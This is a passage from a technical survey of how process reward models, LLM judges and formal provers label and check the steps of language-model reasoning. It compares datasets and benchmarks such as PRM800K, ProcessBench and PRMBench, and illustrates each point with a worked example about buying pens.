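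Wang and colleagues used K = 8 and labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They trained their checker on the hard labels.

The method can give a false step a good label. Suppose the completer writes eight continuations of the step "Each pen costs 2 dollars". Five use the false price, subtract 8 from 20 and reach 12 dollars. Two correct the price to 3 dollars, as given in the question, and reach 8 dollars. The last multiplies 4 by 2 and reaches 8 dollars through a second mistake, failing to subtract the cost from 20. Three of the eight answers are right, so the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1, which marks the false step as good in the training data.

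More generally, if each continuation independently has a probability p of reaching the right answer, the hard label is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With K = 8, a false step from which the completer still reaches the right answer 20% of the time gets a hard label of 1 in 83% of cases. The opposite error happens on difficult problems, where a correct step from which only 5% of continuations succeed gets a hard label of 0 in 66% of cases. Taking more samples reduces the second error but makes the first more common. With K = 32, the correct step gets a 0 in only 19% of cases, but the false step gets a 1 almost every time.

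These labels record a step's utility, as defined earlier, and not whether it is true or follows from what came before. They also depend on the completer, since a stronger model will recover from more mistakes. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, object that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues from it. They used seven Qwen models as completers on part of PRM800K, and the resulting hard labels matched the human labels on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. A larger completer didn't help much. The general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, less than a mathematical model with 1.5 billion.

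Xie and colleagues reduce the noise by having an LLM judge look for self-correction. A continuation that reaches the right answer only after explicitly revising the step no longer counts as a success for that step. This raised agreement to only between 66.7% and 71.0%. In the pens example, the judge would reject the two successes that correct the price, but the third involves no correction, so the hard label would still be 1.

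Sun and colleagues instead divide the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate from the question alone, and label the step wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. (They weight the continuations by probability, but the example here uses simple counts.) If the completer answers the pens question correctly 95% of the time from the question alone and 37.5% of the time after the false price, the ratio is 0.39 and the step is labelled wrong. This is a better measure of harm, but the remark that 12 is even still passes, because it doesn't reduce the chance of answering 8 dollars.

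Jia and colleagues avoid sampling and train their checker only on whether each final answer is right. They assume that a trace with a right answer has no wrong step. This assumption conflicts with their own definition, under which the even-number trace contains an error, and with the trace error rates in the previous section.

### How the labels affect a checker

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on differently labelled data. They compared the versions on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, and on Best-of-8, which scores only the chosen answer.

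| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench (F1) | Best-of-8 (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| LLM judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The checker trained on human labels was far better at finding errors on ProcessBench than the one trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo data, although it had less than a third as many examples. On Best-of-8, the Monte Carlo checker was ahead by only a point, and all four checkers did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The Best-of-8 result is therefore weak evidence that Monte Carlo labels are better for choosing answers, but the gap on ProcessBench is too large to dismiss.

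PRM800K also differs from the Qwen team's data in its problems and solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. The comparison with the LLM judge is more controlled because both sets of labels are for the same 860,000 solutions. It shows the same pattern, with smaller differences.

The checker trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo data did worst on hard problems. On GSM8K it scored 74.0, higher than the 68.2 of the checker trained on human labels. On the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH it scored only 19.8, against 44.3. It correctly classified 54.4% of the fault-free solutions there, compared with 86.3% for the checker trained on human labels. A possible explanation is that many correct steps on hard problems were labelled 0 because no continuation succeeded.

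Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal on Best-of-8 to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Best-of-8 rewards a checker for choosing such a solution, so a checker that notices the fault can score lower. They then looked only at the ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer and a wrong step. A checker trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of these cases, averaged over the four problem sets. The same model trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

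The scores of other teams' checkers support the same conclusion. In Best-of-N, a developer usually combines the step scores by multiplying them or taking the minimum, so the lowest score matters most. For four publicly available checkers, the lowest score fell on the final step, which normally states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these checkers had shifted from judging the process towards judging the outcome.

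Their remedy is a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and an LLM judge place the first error at the same step. The filter removed about 60% of the 860,000 examples, yet a checker trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team released a 7-billion-parameter checker trained on 1.5 million filtered examples. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 on Best-of-8, and it found the wrong step in 53.9% of the flawed solutions that still reached the right answer.

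The filter makes labels more reliable by discarding solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels disagree. In the pens example, the judge would flag the false price but the Monte Carlo label would mark it as correct, so the filter would discard the solution. The remaining labels still don't distinguish false steps from steps that don't follow from earlier ones.

### Datasets that record more than one property

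Jacovi and colleagues (2024) separate the properties more clearly in REVEAL, a dataset of model answers to open-domain questions. Its annotators judged whether a step is relevant to the question, whether sources support it (attribution), and whether it follows from earlier steps (logical correctness). Relevance labels identify tangents, attribution labels identify content faults, and logical correctness labels identify non sequiturs. Attribution is close to groundedness. The misread price would fail on attribution, but the calculations that follow it would pass on logical correctness. The even-number step would fail only on logical correctness.

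ReasonEval, by Xia and colleagues (2024), scores each step for validity and redundancy, but derives both from PRM800K's three ratings. Positive and neutral steps count as valid, and neutral steps also count as redundant. If the model gives a step a 60% chance of being positive, 30% of being neutral and 10% of being negative, its validity is 0.9 and its redundancy 0.3. The two scores separate padding from error, but "invalid" means the same as PRM800K's negative rating, so the validity score doesn't distinguish misread numbers from non sequiturs.

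*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) obtains error types with the help of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary prose and Lean's formal language. Lean finds the first step that fails, and a second model determines whether the mathematics or only the formal code is wrong and classifies the failure. The classes include unjustified assumptions, which are claims that the preceding steps don't support (a structural fault), and false algebraic manipulations (a content fault). The dataset has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 step labels. Unjustified assumptions are the most common first error.

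But these structural labels are noisy. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, read 30 steps from the unjustified-assumption class without their labels, and it judged 13 of them correct and justified. In most of those 13, the prose was probably sound and the Lean code had failed for a formal reason, which the labelling model misclassified as a mathematical error. The dataset also gives a class only to the first error and marks every later step as incorrect. If a proof stops too early, its last step counts as the error, even when that step is a harmless definition such as "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i".

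A trained checker may pick up its dataset's rule about missing justifications. LeanPRM penalises any unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A checker trained on LeanPRM beat one trained on PRM800K on four of five tests but scored lower on ProcessBench (74.9 against 83.0). Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the different rules explain most of this gap, but they haven't tested this directly.

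Sometimes developers know the type of error but don't train the checker to identify it. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), a program builds chains of symbolic reasoning and records the type of each error it introduces. The checker is trained only to predict whether the current step is valid given the steps before it.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labels the steps of agents that use software tools. The dataset has 1,000 runs by five models, with 8,509 labelled steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. For example, opening a valid web address that returns an error page gets 0. The −1 label covers both content faults, such as misreading a tool's output, and structural faults, such as repeating a failed action without changing strategy.

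AgentProcessBench adds a rule that, after an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated part of the task. Unlike first-error labels, these labels can therefore show a repair or sound work elsewhere in the task, but they don't distinguish an inherited error from a new one. In failed runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, 64.6% of steps were labelled −1. Fan and colleagues infer from such figures that runs fail because mistakes accumulate, but under their rule one early mistake could produce the same percentage.

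| Dataset | What a bad label means | Steps after the first error | Separates structural from content faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | The step is false, unclear, irrelevant or unreasonable | Mostly unlabelled | No |
| ProcessBench | This is the first error of any kind | Unlabelled | No |
| Math-Shepherd | No sampled continuation reached the right answer | Labelled by the same test | No |
| REVEAL | The step fails on relevance, attribution or logic | Labelled | Yes |
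| ReasonEval | The step is invalid or redundant | As in PRM800K | No, but separates redundancy |
| LeanPRM | The step fails a formal check, or comes after one that did | All marked incorrect | Partly, for the first error |
| AgentProcessBench | The step is wrong, harmful or dependent on an error | −1 if they depend on it | No |

PRMBench, a test for step checkers that the next section describes, also labels errors by type.

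Finer labels are useful only if annotators can apply them consistently. In AgentProcessBench, two experts labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.767, which means they achieved about 77% of the possible agreement beyond the roughly 53% expected by chance. The experts could see labels suggested by three language models, which may have brought their judgements closer together. They did not simply copy these suggestions, since the final labels matched those of each model only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time.

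Agreement can be much lower for the reasoning itself. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a language model to label the steps of systems that search for documents before answering. When a frontier model audited the labels, kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. To label a reasoning step, the model had to decide whether a passage contributed new and useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the 0.12 figure is uncertain. But it is consistent with the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, who abandoned coherence labels after their annotators put almost every trace in the same category.

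## Which faults do step checkers catch?

Most trained checkers give a single score that covers both false statements and steps that don't follow from earlier ones. Researchers can learn which faults lower the score by inserting each kind of fault into correct solutions and counting how many the checker flags. Which faults a checker catches depends partly on how it works.

### Three kinds of checker

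A PRM with a scoring head is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number instead of the next word. The model reads the question and the trace up to a given step, and the layer outputs a score q between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the trace is good so far. If the label y is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training reduces the average of

−[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

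over all labelled steps. A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 when the step is good and 2.30 when it is bad.

As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* points out, this objective treats every step as a separate problem, so nothing ties the score after one step to the score after the next. The paper's alternative estimates two probabilities for each step: α, that the step breaks a trace that was valid until then, and β, that it repairs a trace with an unresolved error. The probability p that the trace is currently valid then becomes

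p(t) = p(t − 1)(1 − α) + (1 − p(t − 1))β.

Suppose p starts at 1 and the checker gives the misread price of Ana's pens a break probability α of 0.9, which lowers p to 0.1. The next step, "The four pens cost 8 dollars", follows correctly from the false price. With α at 0.05 and the repair probability β at 0.02, p rises only to about 0.11, so the inherited error keeps the score low without counting as a new mistake. If the model then corrects the price to 3 dollars and recalculates the cost, a β of 0.8 raises p to about 0.82.

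An LLM judge needs only a prompt, with no extra layer. Lee and Hockenmaier describe three formats, in which the judge gives a verdict on the whole trace, finds the first wrong step, or assesses one step given the question and the steps before it. The choice of format affects how well the judge catches structural faults. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) compared two formats, using GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge research agents. Judging piece by piece was better at exposing local faults such as omitted evidence, while judging the whole response was better at exposing answers that had drifted off topic.

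Generative verifiers fall between PRMs and judges. They write a critique of a step, then give a score or verdict based on it. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check four things about each step: whether it agrees with earlier steps, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether its logic and calculation are correct, and whether it still helps solve the problem. In the pens example, the calculation check should catch "4 × 3 = 11", and the checks on later use and on the problem should catch the conversion into nickels.

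GPRM checks each step using its verdicts on earlier steps and the rest of the trace, including later steps. In a test of finding the first error, adding the later steps reduced the share of errors it placed at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to detours that look wrong until later steps use them. The disadvantage is that checking a candidate step in a tree search takes more compute, because a model must first generate the steps that follow it.

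### Planted faults in PRMBench

*PRMBENCH*, by Song, Su and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed comparison of fault types. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain particular faults. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps in nine classes. Eight classes contain planted faults and have about 750 problems each. The ninth has 165 problems with alternative correct solutions, so it tests only for false alarms. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the benchmark and accepted over 92% of the edits as correct.

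The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. Here F1 combines precision and recall, unlike in ProcessBench. Only about 16% of the steps are wrong, so a checker that approved every step would get nearly 92 for recognising correct steps and 0 for finding wrong ones, or about 46 overall.

| Fault | What the edit does | Average of 14 PRMs | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking as judge | GPRM-14B (2026) | Humans |
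|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Adds steps that contribute nothing | 50.5 | 50.4 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 80.2 |
| Circularity | Leads back to an earlier step | 52.9 | 58.8 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 81.7 |
| Missing premise | Leaves out a necessary condition or assumption | 54.4 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 81.6 |
| Contradiction | Puts a step in conflict with another | 58.1 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| False statement | Contradicts an established truth | 61.5 | 73.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 84.8 |
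| Misapplied rule | Uses a rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 56.3 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 81.3 |
| Confident falsehood | States something false with great certainty | 64.2 | 78.6 | 71.8 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| Subtle falsehood | Alters a statement so that it still looks right | 59.5 | 71.2 | 65.7 | 75.2 | 82.1 |
| No fault | Gives a different correct solution | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 96.2 |

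The first four faults are structural and the next four concern content. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter checker, the best PRM in the original study, scored between 71 and 79 on every content fault but only 50.4 on redundancy, barely better than approving everything. It also did much worse on circularity and missing premises than on false statements. People scored only three to five points lower on redundancy, circularity and missing premises than on false statements.

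The same checker scored 71.1 on contradictions, an exception to the pattern. This is probably because two contradictory statements can't both be true, so a trace with a contradiction always contains a false statement. A checker that only looks for false statements can therefore catch many contradictions without comparing steps. Looking for false statements doesn't help in the same way with redundancy, where every step may be true, or with a missing premise, where the fault is an omission.

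The training labels may also explain the low redundancy scores. PRM800K rates correct but useless steps as neutral, and developers often count neutral steps as acceptable. A PRM trained this way matches its labels when it approves a redundant step. ReasonEval-7B, which scores redundancy separately, got 61.0 on this class, the highest of the 14 PRMs. It got only 50.1 on circularity, so what it learned about redundant steps did not carry over to circular reasoning.

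The position of a fault may also affect whether it is caught. Song and colleagues found that PRMs detect errors better when they come later in a solution. On average, the first planted fault is at about step 5 for circularity and step 6 for missing premises, but at step 11 for confident falsehoods, so position may explain part of the gap between these classes. But position can't explain the redundancy scores, because redundant steps first appear at about step 8, the same as plain false statements.

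General language models prompted as judges scored more evenly across fault types. Gemini 2.0 Thinking scored 68.5 on redundancy, only four points below its score on false statements. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 65.6 on redundancy, though it was tested on only 394 problems sampled from the whole benchmark. Neither did well on missing premises, where all four proprietary judges scored between 60 and 63.

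Those results date from early 2025, and GPRM-14B is a much newer checker. It beats the older Qwen checker on all eight faults, with the largest gain on redundancy (19 points). The question of whether later steps use the current one is in effect a test for redundancy, so this gain makes sense. But GPRM-14B still scores about 14 points lower on missing premises than on false statements, a slightly larger gap than the Qwen checker's.

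These gains may also be partly specific to the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained GPRM on solutions with deliberately injected errors and on hard examples from PRM800K. PRMBench consists of PRM800K solutions with injected errors, drawn from both the training and test sets of PRM800K, so GPRM may have been trained on some of the same problems.

### Why checkers approve too much

Step checkers are biased towards approving steps, which their scores don't show. ReasonEval-7B recognised 95.5% of the correct steps in PRMBench but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones. The judges were less biased. GPT-4o, for example, recognised 82.9% of correct steps and caught 58.2% of wrong ones.

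*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the bias to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because a solution can contain many good steps and still fail at one. A checker that had learned nothing about individual steps would minimise its training loss by scoring every step at about 0.73, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so it would approve every step.

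Approving a bad solution does more harm than rejecting a good one when the checker chooses between answers. Let p be the share of solutions that are good and α the share of bad solutions that the checker approves. If it approves every good solution and the developer draws enough samples, the chance that Best-of-N picks a good one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

If half the solutions are good, and a checker approves all of those and 30% of the bad ones, then on average 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15), or 77%, of the approved solutions are good. Drawing more samples doesn't raise that share. If a checker instead approves no bad solutions but rejects many good ones, every approved solution is good, but the developer has to draw more samples to find one.

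To reduce the bias, Agrawal and colleagues train the checker on pairs of possible next steps, one good and one bad, that follow the same earlier steps. The checker only has to rank the good step higher. The training objective is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the good and bad steps, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

They obtained about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K's ratings and increased this to about 220,000 by taking a later step from the same solution and using it as a bad next step at an earlier point. In the pens example, "20 − 12 = 8" would be a bad continuation of "Each pen costs 3 dollars". The equation is true and relevant, but nothing before it shows where the 12 comes from. This gives the checker many examples of true statements that are unsupported where they appear, without new human labels. After the new training,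 the checker approved 47.1% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, down from 69.3%.

A checker can also err by rejecting too many steps. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which covers 14 types of error in medical reasoning, tested a medical PRM that caught about 80% of redundant and circular steps but recognised only about 40% of correct ones. It scored 57.1 on redundancy and 55.6 on circularity, close to the mathematical PRMs, which lose points because they accept too many faulty steps.

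Scores for the same checker can also vary widely between papers. Agrawal and colleagues report that the generative verifier GenPRM-7B scored 50.5 on PRMBench and leaned strongly towards rejection, but Zhang and colleagues report a score of 67.4. Differences of a few points between checkers in separate papers therefore mean little. Comparing one checker's scores across fault types is safer, because those scores come from the same test.

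### Errors that models make unprompted

A planted fault may be easier or harder to detect than one a model makes itself. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems by 15 language models and had annotators mark the first wrong step and its type of error. A knowledge error relies on a false claim from outside the question, a factual error contradicts the question, and a logical error draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from the available information. The table shows how often the four best PRMs and the four best LLM judges approved the wrong step and everything before it.

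| First error | Kind of fault | Missed by PRMs | Missed by LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Content | 67.2% | 28.9% |
| Factual | Content | 51.2% | 22.1% |
| Computational | Content | 54.7% | 36.3% |
| Logical | Structural | 50.5% | 25.1% |

On LSR-Ben, PRMs missed logical errors slightly less often than any other type, and the judges missed them less often than any type except factual errors. This is evidence against the idea that checkers catch errors in content but miss errors in structure. It doesn't contradict the low PRMBench scores for redundancy and circularity, since LSR-Ben has no separate classes for them. A conclusion that doesn't follow is often also false, which gives the checker a second way to catch it. LSR-Ben doesn't record how many of its logical errors ended in a true statement.

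Error type and subject are also hard to separate in these data. Logical errors made up more than 80% of first errors in every logic subset, but only 26% to 44% in the sciences. Most of the PRMs were trained only on mathematics, so they may have done poorly on knowledge errors because those errors involved subjects outside their training, such as biology. The best PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.4 on LSR-Ben, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.4 and 63.8.

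The judges missed fewer errors partly because they flagged more steps. In solutions with an error, they flagged a correct step before it 28.6% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the PRMs. GPT-5.5 did so 41.7% of the time. It also missed 43.2% of computational errors but only 16.5% of logical ones. This may be because Sun and colleagues had turned off its extended reasoning, which left it little chance to redo the arithmetic. With extended reasoning on, its average F1 score on LSR-Ben rose from 50.1 to 58.9.

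### Steps that don't follow and steps that are missing

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested two structural faults separately. They started with 450 PRM800K solutions in which human annotators had rated every step positive. In one version of each solution, a language model rewrote a middle step so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps. In four others, they deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini acted as judges.

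When a judge saw only the rewritten step and the steps before it, it flagged the step in 82.7% to 94.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, but it also flagged 29.6% of the original steps, about three times as many as the other two judges. The judges had more trouble finding the rewritten step in a full solution, naming the right one in 55.8% to 68.0% of cases. They also reported an error in 40.4% to 54.9% of the unchanged solutions.

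The judges may have reached these high detection rates without checking how the steps connect. One kind of rewrite changed "add 19x" to "subtract 19x", which a judge can catch by redoing the algebra. Another changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is a true equation in the wrong place. Mittal and Arike sorted the rewrites by how much of the text had changed, not by whether the new step was false. They found that o4-mini detected errors more reliably in steps with many mathematical symbols, and that the rewrites it accepted tended to be in ordinary prose.

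The judges had more difficulty detecting deleted steps. They rated the completeness of each shortened solution from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, their average ratings were between 2.91 and 3.29. The reference ratings, which GPT-4.1 gave after seeing the original solution and the list of deletions, averaged 2.17. The judges' ratings fell as more steps were deleted, so they noticed the gaps to some extent. But even the best judge's ranking of the solutions by completeness correlated only weakly with the reference ranking (0.33). Because the reference ratings come from a language model, they may be too harsh or too lenient, but this can't easily explain the weak correlation.

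A program that checks formal logic avoids this weakness, because it can't supply a missing premise from general knowledge. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate each step of a proof into formal logic. The theorem prover Prover9 then tested whether the step followed from the premises it cited, and whether the conclusion followed from all the premises the proof had used. This method agreed with human experts on 97.6% to 98.8% of steps. LLM judges, including Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the experts on 77.3% to 87.2%, even though the judges, unlike the prover, had a reference solution.

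The comparison favours the prover because the problems began as formal logic, and Wu and colleagues gave the translator examples of how the formulas matched the sentences. A step about history or biology would be much harder to translate. Still, the judges disagreed with experts on at least one step in eight, even though these steps could be judged almost entirely on their structure.

### Does one skill carry over to another?

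Lee and Hockenmaier compared the scores of many checkers on pairs of criteria to see whether checkers that do well on one also do well on the other. If a checker that is good at finding false statements were also good at finding steps that don't follow, developers could use a single score for both.

The first comparison used REVEAL, which separately labels whether sources support a step (groundedness) and whether the step follows logically (validity). A checker's skill at judging one barely predicted its skill at judging the other. The clearest case was a cross-encoder, a smaller model that reads two passages together and classifies whether one supports the other. It judged groundedness well but scored more than 10 points below the LLM judges on validity.

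The second comparison used two PRMBench classes, contradictions to measure validity and missing premises to measure coherence. Checkers that scored well on one tended to score well on the other, so Lee and Hockenmaier concluded that the two skills very probably transfer. The third comparison was between validity, measured by ProcessBench, and utility, measured by Best-of-N. The correlation was weaker, with an R² of 0.69, meaning that one score accounts for 69% of the variation in the other.

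A correlation across checkers is poor evidence of transfer, because better models tend to be better at everything. Similarly, students who work hard tend to get good marks in both French and chemistry, but that doesn't mean learning French teaches them chemistry.

Song and colleagues' scores for 25 models allow a test of this explanation. Contradiction scores correlate with missing-premise scores (r = 0.73), but both correlate more strongly with scores on plain false statements (r = 0.84 for contradictions and r = 0.93 for missing premises). If a shared skill at judging structure linked contradictions and missing premises, some of their correlation should remain among models that are equally good at spotting false statements. However, no positive correlation remains after controlling for false-statement scores. The partial correlation is −0.28, which is not reliably different from zero with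 so few models. Among the 14 PRMs alone, the same control reduces the correlation between the two structural faults from 0.93 to about 0.25, which is also too small to distinguish from zero.

A single model can also be good at catching one structural fault and bad at catching another. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, prompted as a judge, scored 71.6 on contradictions, higher than almost every other model, but 47.4 on missing premises, about what it would get by approving every step.

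The weak correlation in REVEAL is more informative, because more capable models should score higher on both skills. But the comparison used only a few older models, such as PaLM 2, and noisy scores can hide a real correlation. The result shows that a model can be good at one skill without being good at the other, but it doesn't establish that this is still true of current models.

A more direct test is to train a detector on one kind of error and try it on another. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) did this with detectors that read a language model's internal activations. Detectors trained only on reasoning errors also picked out factual errors in four tests. The paper concludes that they detect something closer to general correctness than to any particular kind of reasoning. Because the transfer was from one way of being wrong to another,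 such a detector might well fail to flag a step that is correct but irrelevant, such as the remark that 12 is even.

### Judging structure apart from truth

The hardest case for a grader is a bad step with a true conclusion. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a comparison of automated judges, lists "fallacy oversight" as a bias in which a judge ignores broken logic and looks only at the result. For instance, a judge may overlook nonsensical reasoning in a response that correctly concludes that 3.8 is greater than 3.11.

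A fair test of a step checker has to compare responses with the same answer. In the benchmark from *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), a judge chooses between two responses to a question about an image. Both responses give the same correct answer, but one contains a planted fault. The benchmark classes contradictions, circular dependencies and unsupported inferences separately from misread images and minor slips, so it can show whether a judge misses structural faults in particular.

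This bias may be one reason the Qwen team's checkers missed so many wrong steps in solutions with a right answer. But the misses alone don't prove this, because an error that doesn't change the answer may be harder to see.

A believable conclusion can have the same effect as a right answer. Every statement in the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" is true, but the argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers. The argument "All animals with wings can fly. Penguins have wings. So penguins can fly" is valid, although its conclusion is false. People often accept arguments like the first and reject arguments like the second. Lampinen and other researchers found similar content effects in language models, and *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites later work that traced them to model components that encode beliefs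 about the world, which can interfere with the components that carry out logical inference.

SemEval-2026 Task 11, a shared competition for research teams, measures this effect. Its English validity test has 960 syllogisms, which are short arguments like the two above, divided equally between valid and believable, valid and unbelievable, invalid and believable, and invalid and unbelievable. Other parts of the task add more languages and irrelevant premises. As *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the content effect (CE) averages the differences in a system's accuracy between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable ones. The final score is

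accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)).

If accuracy and content effect are both in percentage points, a system with 90% accuracy and a content effect of 10 scores only about 26, while one with 80% accuracy and no content effect scores 80.

Some teams tried to keep beliefs out of the decision altogether. FregeLogic and the UFAL-CUNI system combine a language model with formal logic. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, instead trained a small model on rule-generated syllogisms and added a penalty for predictions that vary with plausibility. Both approaches are based on the idea that developers have to build in the ability to judge structure separately from truth.

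Reasoning traces are much longer than syllogisms and may make the problem worse. A grader of the even-number trace can easily work out the change from the question, see that the answer matches, and pass the step without checking whether 12 being even is relevant to the answer.

Fluent wording may influence PRMs in a similar way. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., March 2026) stress-tested PRMs and found that their scores can follow the style of reasoning more closely than its logic. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin et al., June 2026) found that scores can also change when a solution's correctness does not.

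## How is coherence measured?

Most step checkers learn from labels that combine judgments of structure and truth. Another group of metrics scores how the steps of a trace connect, in principle without using the final answer. Lee and Hockenmaier define coherence only as whether earlier steps have supplied what a step needs, but the developers of these metrics use the word more broadly. Depending on the metric, it can also cover an absence of contradictions, smooth progress between steps, or a lack of repetition.

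The examples below use the question about Ana's pens to show how these metrics differ. A model would normally supply the probabilities, labels and preferences. The ones here are illustrative, and each score is calculated from them using the metric's formula.

### Entailment and contradiction

The oldest of these metrics use models built for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The model is given a premise and a claim, and it outputs probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) describes two sets of metrics from 2023, ROSCOE and ReCEval, that applied such models to reasoning traces. ROSCOE combines entailment and contradiction with scores for fluency and for how similar the steps are in meaning. ReCEval combines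 entailment with a measure of how much new information each step adds.

In its simplest form, a contradiction score for a trace is

1 − max P(step i contradicts step j), over all pairs with j < i.

An entailment score is the lowest probability, over all steps, that the preceding text entails the step. In the even-number trace, the model might give "12 is even, so the change is 8 dollars" a probability of 0.05 for entailment, 0.02 for contradiction and 0.93 for neither. The contradiction score is then 0.98 and the entailment score 0.05, so only the entailment score detects the non sequitur. A contradiction score also misses tangents, such as converting dollars into nickels, because they don't contradict the preceding text.

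The entailment score is stricter, but it depends on which text the model is given as the premise. If the premise is only the previous sentence, the sound step "20 − 12 = 8" fails because the 20 comes from the question. If the premise is the question and all earlier steps, the bare answer passes because the question entails it. Long traces are also harder to score, because the few facts a step needs may be scattered among hundreds of irrelevant sentences.

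### Premise graphs

A premise graph avoids this problem by choosing the premises before checking the step. In the method of Mukherjee and colleagues described earlier, a language model lists the earlier steps that each step uses, and a judge then checks the step against those alone. For the sound trace, the list might look like this:

| Step | Premises |
|---|---|
| 1. Each pen costs 3 dollars. | The question |
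| 2. 4 × 3 = 12. | The question (4 pens), step 1 |
| 3. 20 − 12 = 8. | The question (20-dollar note), step 2 |
| 4. The change is 8 dollars. | Step 3 |

The graph shows directly when steps are shuffled, because step 3 would lack a premise if it came before step 2. It also shows the problem with the bare answer, provided the grader requires an earlier step to give the cost of the four pens.

This check can go wrong when the model chooses the premises. A model that looks for facts sufficient to verify a step may ignore that 12 is even and pass the earlier even-number trace. If the model lists only the reasons stated in the trace, it will include that 12 is even, and the step will correctly fail the check. But using only stated reasons would also reject many acceptable steps, because people and models often leave obvious reasons unstated.

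A program can use the graph to find tangents without judging whether the steps are true. It starts from the answer, follows the links backwards and marks every step it reaches. In the trace about cents, it would mark three of the five steps: "The change is 8 dollars", "20 − 12 = 8" and "4 × 3 = 12". It would not reach the price in cents or the conversion into quarters, dimes and nickels, because neither contributes to the answer. In longer traces, a sensible attempt that the model later abandoned would also be unmarked, so this test alone can't distinguish padding from exploration.

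### Conversion to logic

Once the premises are known, a theorem prover can replace the judge by checking a language model's translation of each step, as Wu and colleagues did. The prover can derive "change = 8" from "cost = 4 × 3" and "change = 20 − cost", but it rejects the even-number step because nothing about the change follows from "cost = 12" and "12 is even". As with the premise graph, this works only if the prover may not use other facts from the question.

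The prover accepts every step after the misread price, as a structural metric should, because those steps follow from a price of 2 dollars. It also accepts the coin conversions, since a true but useless step is still valid. The main risk is in the translation. If the translator adds a missing premise, the prover will accept an argument that isn't in the trace. Wu and colleagues reported close agreement with human experts, but on problems that began as formal logic, where translation is easier.

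### Argument structure

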